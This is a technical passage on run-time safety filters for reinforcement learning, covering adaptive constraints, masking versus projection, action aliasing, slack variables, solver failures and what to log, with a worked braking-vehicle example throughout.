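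With B = 10, N = 100, R = 1, ρ = 2 and both weights equal to 1, the limit is 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033. LILAC+ enforces all three constraints by taking their maximum.

The speed comparison doesn't account for how long the agent takes to recover. Tomashevskiy estimates the agent's capacity from the largest recent change of context after which the filter returned to admissible actions without a fallback. An agent that needed 50 steps to recover from that change gets the same estimate as one that needed two.

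The per-step and budget claims depend on five assumptions:

1. The detected and predicted contexts are accurate enough.
2. The three constraints correctly express the intended safety requirement in that context.
3. The budget limit is a valid share of the remaining budget.
4. An admissible action, or a feasible fallback, exists.
5. The context changes slowly enough for the predictions to remain useful.

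Tomashevskiy assumes without proving that an admissible action exists at each step. None of the three constraints ensures that an action admissible now leads to a state that also has an admissible action. All three can also tighten between steps, and they can conflict, so that no action satisfies them all.

The correction rule is undefined if the admissible set is empty, meaning that no action satisfies all the constraints. Any fallback action then violates at least one constraint, so the per-step guarantee doesn't cover that step, though executing the fallback may still be sensible.

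The highway-merging test mentioned earlier used strong changes of context. The table gives the full comparison, with means and standard deviations over 30 runs from 10 random seeds:

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 ± 15.05 | 177.56 ± 8.87 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 ± 0.09 | 119.48 ± 2.74 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 109.70 ± 1.21 |

Fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations. Adaptive constraints prevented about two thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by another 8%. A stricter fixed constraint might prevent as many violations for a similar loss of reward, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

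A failed premise or a gap in the constraints may explain the remaining violations. The violation figure for each run is probably an average, because whole-number counts with a mean of 1.55 would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 or more, far above the reported spread of 0.01. Single episodes may vary much more than that reported spread.

The test also provides little evidence about errors in detecting the context, because the detector reads the active context directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer how aggressive other drivers are from their movements, and might take several seconds to detect a change. Tomashevskiy also tested conditions absent from training, which makes prediction harder, but the detector still read the context from the simulator.

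### When conditions change abruptly

Tomashevskiy distinguishes two ways a filter can fail when conditions change. The constraint can become obsolete, or the filter can update it correctly but too late.

Suppose the braking vehicle is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s when it starts to rain. With wet brakes, the safe set is d ≥ v²/8, or 50 m at this speed, so the vehicle can still stop. But the filter still enforces d ≥ v²/10, which was valid until the rain began and is now *obsolete*, so it lets the vehicle coast to 40 m. Even with full braking from there, the vehicle hits the wall at 8.9 m/s.

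Now suppose the rain begins when the vehicle is 42 m from the wall, and the filter updates its constraint immediately. The update is correct, but the vehicle is already outside the new safe set and hits the wall at 8 m/s even with full braking. A faster detector wouldn't help, because the update had no delay.

The filter needs a warning of rain early enough for immediate full braking to bring the vehicle into the new safe set before the rain starts. How early depends on the vehicle's state. At 20 m/s, the filter needs one half-second step of warning from a gap of 48 m, three steps from 45 m and five from 42 m. If it can rely on five steps of warning, it can allow gaps down to 41.4 m at this speed. If rain can start without warning, it has to enforce a gap of at least 50 m even while the road is dry.

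The two failures look different in a log. If the constraint is obsolete, the checks keep passing, but the error shows up in the residuals. If the constraint is updated too late, its value changes sign at the update. For example, at 42 m and 20 m/s, the value drops from 2 m under d − v²/10 to −8 m under d − v²/8.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily correct a risk estimate when conditions change. The adaptive shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates its estimates as the agent learns, but assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot slips in 50 of 1,000 trials on a dry floor, and then in 50 of 100 trials after the floor gets wet. Pooling all the trials gives an estimated risk of about 9%, although the robot now slips about half the time.

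*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a filter for changes that the agent can't observe directly. A model trained on earlier data infers the current dynamics. The filter uses conformal prediction, which derives error margins from past prediction errors, to reject actions that may be unsafe. It reduced violations in simulated tasks whose conditions differed from those in training. But the theoretical result relates prediction errors to a bound on the *average* cost rate, so it doesn't rule out a violation at any particular step. Standard conformal prediction also assumes that new errors resemble the recorded ones, which may not hold just after an abrupt change.

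Safety also depends on whether an update loosens or tightens the rule. The framework in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) lets experts specify shields that become more permissive as the system gathers knowledge, with probabilistic safety guarantees. A vehicle can switch from the rule for wet brakes to the rule for dry ones without leaving the safe set, because every state allowed by the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one. Switching back when it starts to rain can leave the vehicle outside the safe set, so the filter needs enough warning before it tightens the rule.

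## Correcting actions at run time, and what to do when none is admissible

The filter must choose among the admissible actions, and how it chooses affects how well the policy learns. If a constraint tightens without warning, there may be no admissible action left, but the motor still needs a command.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort these methods into three groups. Suppose the vehicle is 45 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. The admissible accelerations then run from −5 to −2.42 m/s², but the policy proposes coasting.

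*Masking* acts before the policy chooses. The filter computes the whole set of verified actions, and the policy picks from that set. With finitely many actions, the filter checks each one, sets the probability of the unverified ones to zero and rescales the rest. If the policy gives −5, −3, 0 and 3 m/s² the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, masking changes them to 0.25, 0.75, 0 and 0. With a continuous action, the filter can squeeze the full range into the admissible one. For the vehicle, this means

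a_executed = −5 + (a + 5) × 2.58/8,

which turns coasting into −3.39. It also changes proposals that were already admissible, such as −3, which becomes −4.36. Masking needs an explicit description of the set, and this version works only if the set is a box (an interval for each action variable).

With *replacement*, the filter executes the proposed action if it passes the check. Otherwise, it executes an action that doesn't depend on the proposal, either from a failsafe controller (here −5) or drawn at random from the verified set. With a failsafe controller, replacement needs only one verified action.

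*Projection* replaces the proposed action with the closest verified action, here −2.42. It works only if the optimisation problem has a solution and the solver finds it in time.

The choice also affects the next step. After −2.42 the vehicle can only brake fully, whereas after −5 it still has 5 m to spare and can choose any acceleration from −5 to −2.06. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where projection quickly left an agent with a very small set of safe actions when it proposed several unsafe ones in a row.

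### Which method worked best

The comparison used the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, with five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions) and ten random seeds for each. All three methods used the same set of safe states. The filtered agents never broke constraints, while the unfiltered agents still did so after training had converged. Averaged over the algorithms, replacement with a random verified action earned the most reward on the quadrotor task, and it intervened much less often than projection.

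This ranking may not hold for other tasks. In both tasks, the safe set surrounded the balanced position the agent had to hold, so safe actions usually helped with the task too. For a robot that must pass close to obstacles, a random safe action may well lead away from the goal.

Krasowski and colleagues also tested what the learning algorithm should record when the filter changes an action. Recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward worked best, and agents trained this way earned more reward than unfiltered ones. Recording the executed action helped when the filter used projection but hurt when it used replacement, most clearly with PPO, which is designed to train on data from the current policy.

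### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose the policy proposes full throttle at 45 m and 20 m/s. Projection changes this to −2.42, and would do the same to coasting or −2. All three proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the policy can't learn that −2 was nearly right and full throttle was far off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

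Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total reward that follows an action, and then shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, a perfect critic gives every acceleration above −2.42 the same value, so the slope of its estimate is zero there and the policy gets no training signal. If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy, training differentiates through it. The layer outputs the smaller of a and −2.42, so its derivative is also zero when a is above −2.42. With several action variables, the signal disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the admissible set.

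Markgraf and colleagues predicted that aliasing would do more damage with the filter inside the policy than with the filter in the environment. In the environment version, the critic's errors may leave some slope, since a real critic is never perfect. They tested this with TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy and steering past obstacles. Treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly more reward in every task except the pendulum, where the two versions were close. Several runs with the filter inside the policy did not converge. The two versions are mathematically identical with A2C, which uses a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states.

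A penalty proportional to the squared correction restores the missing signal. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 29.4 for full throttle, 5.9 for coasting and only 0.18 for a proposal of −2, so training pushes the policy towards the admissible range. With a comparable remedy, the version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the other version in all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The weight must be chosen carefully, because large weights noticeably reduced the reward on the pendulum. With A2C, every remedy slightly reduced performance on the obstacle task.

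The small sets that projection leaves behind are a more likely reason than aliasing for why replacement did better than projection in the earlier benchmark. Aliasing probably doesn't explain the difference, because replacement also treats all unsafe proposals alike, executing an action that doesn't depend on them.

### When filtering costs no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce the reward that an agent can eventually reach. Their theorem compares the best policy trained and run with a filter to the best policy that never risks a failure, and the two earn the same. The proof has two halves:

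- A policy that is always safe proposes only actions that the filter passes, so it earns the same with the filter as without it. The best result with the filter is therefore at least as good as that of the best safe policy.
- With the filter on, the executed actions are always safe, whatever the policy proposes. The best result with the filter therefore can't be better than that of the best safe policy.

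The first half requires a *perfect* filter, one that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest controlled invariant set. For the vehicle, this filter checks that the next state satisfies d ≥ v²/10. The theorem doesn't apply to the cautious rule d ≥ v²/8, because that rule limits the vehicle to 17.9 m/s at a gap of 40 m, where a safe policy could drive at 20 m/s. Oh and colleagues also assume that every episode starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, the same filter stays in place after training, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The last assumption excludes filters such as LILAC+, which adjust their constraints to the traffic.

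The theorem concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training finds it. An algorithm with a convergence proof for ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, but neural-network methods usually lack such proofs, and aliasing can slow them down. The theorem's benchmark is the best *safe* policy, so the agent still loses the reward from any shortcut that the safety requirement itself rules out.

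They tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five random seeds for each of two tasks. One filter worked like model predictive shielding, with a learned fallback that had to stop the car safely, and had no violations. The other relied on a learned estimate of whether the state was safe and had some violations, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final reward was at least as high as with those two methods. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results suggest that its conclusion may still hold with some approximation. The violation counts exclude the earlier training of the fallback and the safety estimate, which took place in a simulator.

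### Failures when an admissible action exists

A filter can execute an unsafe action, or report that there is no safe one, even though the admissible set isn't empty.

A solver that runs out of time may return an unfinished result. If it starts from the policy's proposal and works towards the limit, it might stop at −1 when the limit is −2.42. The filter should therefore check every result with a single evaluation of h(s, a) before executing it, and use the stored fallback if the result fails.

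A *local solver* improves its current guess in small steps and can get stuck. Suppose a drone could pass a tree on the right, but the solver starts with a path on the left, where the gap is 10 cm too narrow. Every small change to this path makes the violation worse, so the solver reports that no path exists. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) describes a solver that tries to reduce the violation when it is in difficulty, but notes that this phase may find no acceptable point. According to *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018), penalties for violating constraints let the solver continue after an infeasible step, but it may still converge to an inadmissible point. Starting the solver from several different guesses, including the stored fallback plan, makes this failure less likely.

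*Numerical tolerance* matters most at the boundary. The exact limit at 45 m and 20 m/s is about −2.42195, so the rounded value −2.42 is slightly too weak. It leaves the vehicle 4 mm less than it needs to stop, so no action is admissible at the next step. With full braking, the vehicle would touch the wall at 0.2 m/s, which is harmless, but the filter's safety proof no longer holds. Krasowski and colleagues had this problem with projection. When small errors left the optimisation without a solution, they had to reuse earlier solutions or switch to a failsafe controller.

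Using separate thresholds for the solver and the final check helps here. The solver searches for an action that leaves a margin of at least 1 cm, and the check accepts any action that leaves a margin of at least zero. If the solver fails at the edge of its stricter set, full braking still keeps the 1 cm margin and passes the check.

*Removing the filter after training* takes away something the policy may have come to depend on, as in the drone experiments of Yun and colleagues. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that training with a filter always carries this risk. Without a penalty, a policy that proposes full throttle at 45 m earns the same reward as one that proposes −2.42, so training does not favor the safe proposal.

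### Finding out why the set is empty

While the stored fallback runs, the filter or an engineer can look for the cause, which determines whether another response would be better and what the designer has to change. The table gives a test for each cause, with an example at 20 m/s:

| Cause | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solver error | A known action, such as the next one in the stored plan, satisfies every constraint | At 45 m, full braking passes but the solver reports failure |
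| Excessive margins | An action appears when the margins are set to zero | A reading of 52 m, when the margins require 55 m |
| Conflicting constraints | Each constraint has an action of its own, but no action satisfies them all | At 45 m with the trailer close behind |
| Changed environment | The last action passed its check, but the constraint has changed since or the new state doesn't match the prediction | Rain begins at 42 m |
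| Start outside the safe set | The set is already empty at the first step, and the best manoeuvre fails in simulation | The run starts at 30 m |

The solver test should come first because it takes the least effort and the other tests rely on a working solver. Several causes can apply at once.

If an action becomes admissible when the margins are set to zero, the margins weren't necessarily too large, since the brakes may really be wet. But we can still say that at a reading of 52 m, the vehicle can stop with wet brakes and a sensor error of one metre, as long as the delay is no more than 0.05 seconds.

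### What the stored fallback still guarantees

After a solver error, the stored fallback plan preserves the full guarantee if the filter verified it at the previous step and its assumptions still hold.

If the environment has changed or the run started outside the safe set, the plan has no valid proof of safety, even if it is still the best option. When constraints conflict, the fallback protects only against the dangers its designer included in the check, so a check that covers the wall but not the car behind gives no protection from the car.

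### Slack variables

A slack variable ξ ≥ 0 lets the action exceed its limit at a price. For the vehicle at 45 m, the filter might solve

minimise (a − a_proposed)² + λξ²

subject to a ≤ −2.42 + ξ,

where λ is the penalty weight. This problem always has a solution, but a solution guarantees nothing about the original constraint unless the slack is zero.

If the policy proposes coasting, the solution is a = −2.42λ/(1 + λ), with a slack of 2.42/(1 + λ). The slack is positive for every finite weight, although all accelerations from −5 to −2.42 are admissible. Positive slack therefore doesn't prove that the admissible set was empty. With a squared penalty, a very small violation costs almost nothing, so the filter always accepts a little of it to stay closer to the proposal. The last column of the table assumes that the vehicle brakes fully from the next step on:

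| Weight λ | Acceleration (m/s²) | Slack (m/s²) | Speed at the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.21 | 1.21 | 5.0 |
| 10 | −2.20 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 100 | −2.40 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

All of these collisions were avoidable. If the penalty is too low, the filter selects a less safe action than it could have, because that action is closer to the policy's.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a filter of this type. The paper presents the slack as a way to relax the constraint when no action can satisfy it, but under the printed formula, every corrected action still violates the constraint unless the estimated uncertainty is zero. The correction also shrinks as the learned safety estimate becomes more uncertain, so the filter gives less protection where the estimate is less reliable, unless the limit already allows for that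 uncertainty.

A very large weight makes the shortfall negligible. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) gives 10¹² as an example, and recommends slack only for low-priority constraints or those that the system may break. But numbers of such different sizes in one problem can cause numerical problems in a solver.

A linear penalty solves the problem exactly if its weight w is large enough. Suppose the filter minimises ½(a − a_proposed)² + wξ. *ElastiQP* (2026), which presents a solver for problems of this form, states that the slack is zero if the original problem has a solution and w exceeds the constraint's *multiplier*. The multiplier is the rate at which ½(a − a_proposed)² would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. For a coasting proposal, the multiplier is 2.42. With w = 3 the filter returns −2.42, while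 with w = 1 it returns −1, which breaks the constraint even though −2.42 would satisfy it.

The multiplier depends on the proposal. It rises to 5.42 if the policy proposes full throttle, and a filter with w = 3 then lets the vehicle coast. According to the 2018 paper on sequential convex programming, designers choose large weights because they are unlikely to know the multipliers in advance. For the vehicle, however, the multiplier can't exceed 8, because no proposal is above 3 and no achievable limit is below −5. If w is above 8, positive slack therefore proves, apart from rounding errors, that no acceleration satisfies the constraint.

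### Compromise or ranking

When the car with the trailer follows closely, the wall requires a ≤ −2.42 and the car requires a ≥ −2. If both constraints have slack with equal squared penalties, and the weight is large enough for the policy's proposal not to matter, the filter minimises

(a + 2.42)² + (a + 2)².

The minimum is at a = −2.21, halfway between the limits, which breaks both constraints by 0.21 m/s², so neither is guaranteed any longer. The vehicle brakes harder than the car behind can and still ends up too close to the wall to stop. If the filter compromises this way at every step, the vehicle brakes at up to 5 m/s² in front of that car and still hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

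Equal linear penalties don't resolve the conflict between the two rules, because the total violation is 0.42 for every action between −2.42 and −2. The choice therefore depends on what the policy proposes. If it proposes coasting, the filter returns −2, which satisfies the rule for the car but breaks the one for the wall.

With ranked constraints, the filter solves one problem after another:

1. Find the smallest possible violation of the most important constraint.
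2. Among the actions that achieve it, find the smallest violation of the next constraint.
3. Among the remaining actions, choose the one closest to the proposal.

If the rule for the wall takes priority, any action at or below −2.42 m/s² satisfies it. Of these, −2.42 violates the rule for the car behind the least, by 0.42 m/s². The guarantee for the wall still holds, at later steps as well, but there is no guarantee for the car behind.

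Ranking actions one step at a time can still violate the less important requirement more than necessary. After the −2.42 m/s² action, the vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s² until it stops, which is 3 m/s² more than the car behind can manage. Braking at a constant 4.44 m/s² from the start would also stop the vehicle at the wall, but would exceed that car's limit by only 2.44 m/s². To find this option, the filter has to rank whole plans rather than single actions.

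### The least-violating action and recovery

If no action satisfies even the most important constraint, the filter can choose the action with the smallest value of h(s, a). For the vehicle at 30 m and 20 m/s, this is full braking, which halves the collision speed compared with coasting. The filter then guarantees only that no other action violates the constraint by less at this step, and the chosen action may not be the least harmful one. For example, if the constraint measures clearance in centimetres, the violation is the same for a drone 10 cm too close to a wall as for one 10 cm too close to a person.

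Some violations are temporary. A drone that a gust pushes out of its permitted corridor can fly back, and a filter should plan for this. The predictive control barrier functions of Wabersich and Zeilinger do so in two stages at every step:

1. The filter finds the smallest slacks with which a plan over the whole horizon exists.
2. It fixes these slacks and looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal.

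Because the first stage ignores the proposed action, the filter can't give up safety to stay closer to that action, as it can with a single squared penalty. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that small slacks aren't enough, because a simple version of this method always has a solution but may never return the system to states where the original filter works. They modify the first stage so that, under their assumptions, the system does return. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) builds on the same two-stage design.

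After such a recovery, the designer can claim that the system returns to the safe set, but not that it was safe in the meantime. This may be good enough for a drone over an empty field, but it doesn't help a vehicle that can no longer stop before hitting a wall.

### What to log

A log that contains only violations can't distinguish a filter that works from one that has been lucky. For every step, the system should record the measured state, the proposed and executed actions, and the constraints and margins in force. Five further records help to find faults:

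- *Interventions*: how often and by how much the filter changed the proposal. If the rate doesn't fall during training, aliasing may be the reason. In one pendulum test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps and the learned controller was reduced to a standard linear one. Safety figures from such a run show very little about the learned policy.
- *Infeasible steps*: every step at which the filter found no action, with the cause if the tests identified one. A solver error and a truly empty set need separate counts, because the designer has to fix different things.
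- *Slack*: the largest value for each constraint, as well as the average. An average slack of 0.001 over 10,000 steps may come from a single step with a slack of 10. *V-OCBF* (2025), which describes a learned barrier filter with a squared penalty, reports slack close to zero throughout its experiments. To judge whether a small slack matters, the designer has to convert it into metres or impact speed.
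- *Solver time*: the longest time and the number of missed deadlines, together with the solver's status message. An average of 5 milliseconds is no comfort if one step took a full second.
- *Fallback use*: when the fallback started, why, and how long it stayed in control.

The log should also record progress on the task, because a filter can satisfy every constraint while the system stands still. For example, a vehicle that stops 30 m from the wall and never moves again has no violations, slack or infeasible steps. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of deadlock among the open problems of barrier-based filters.
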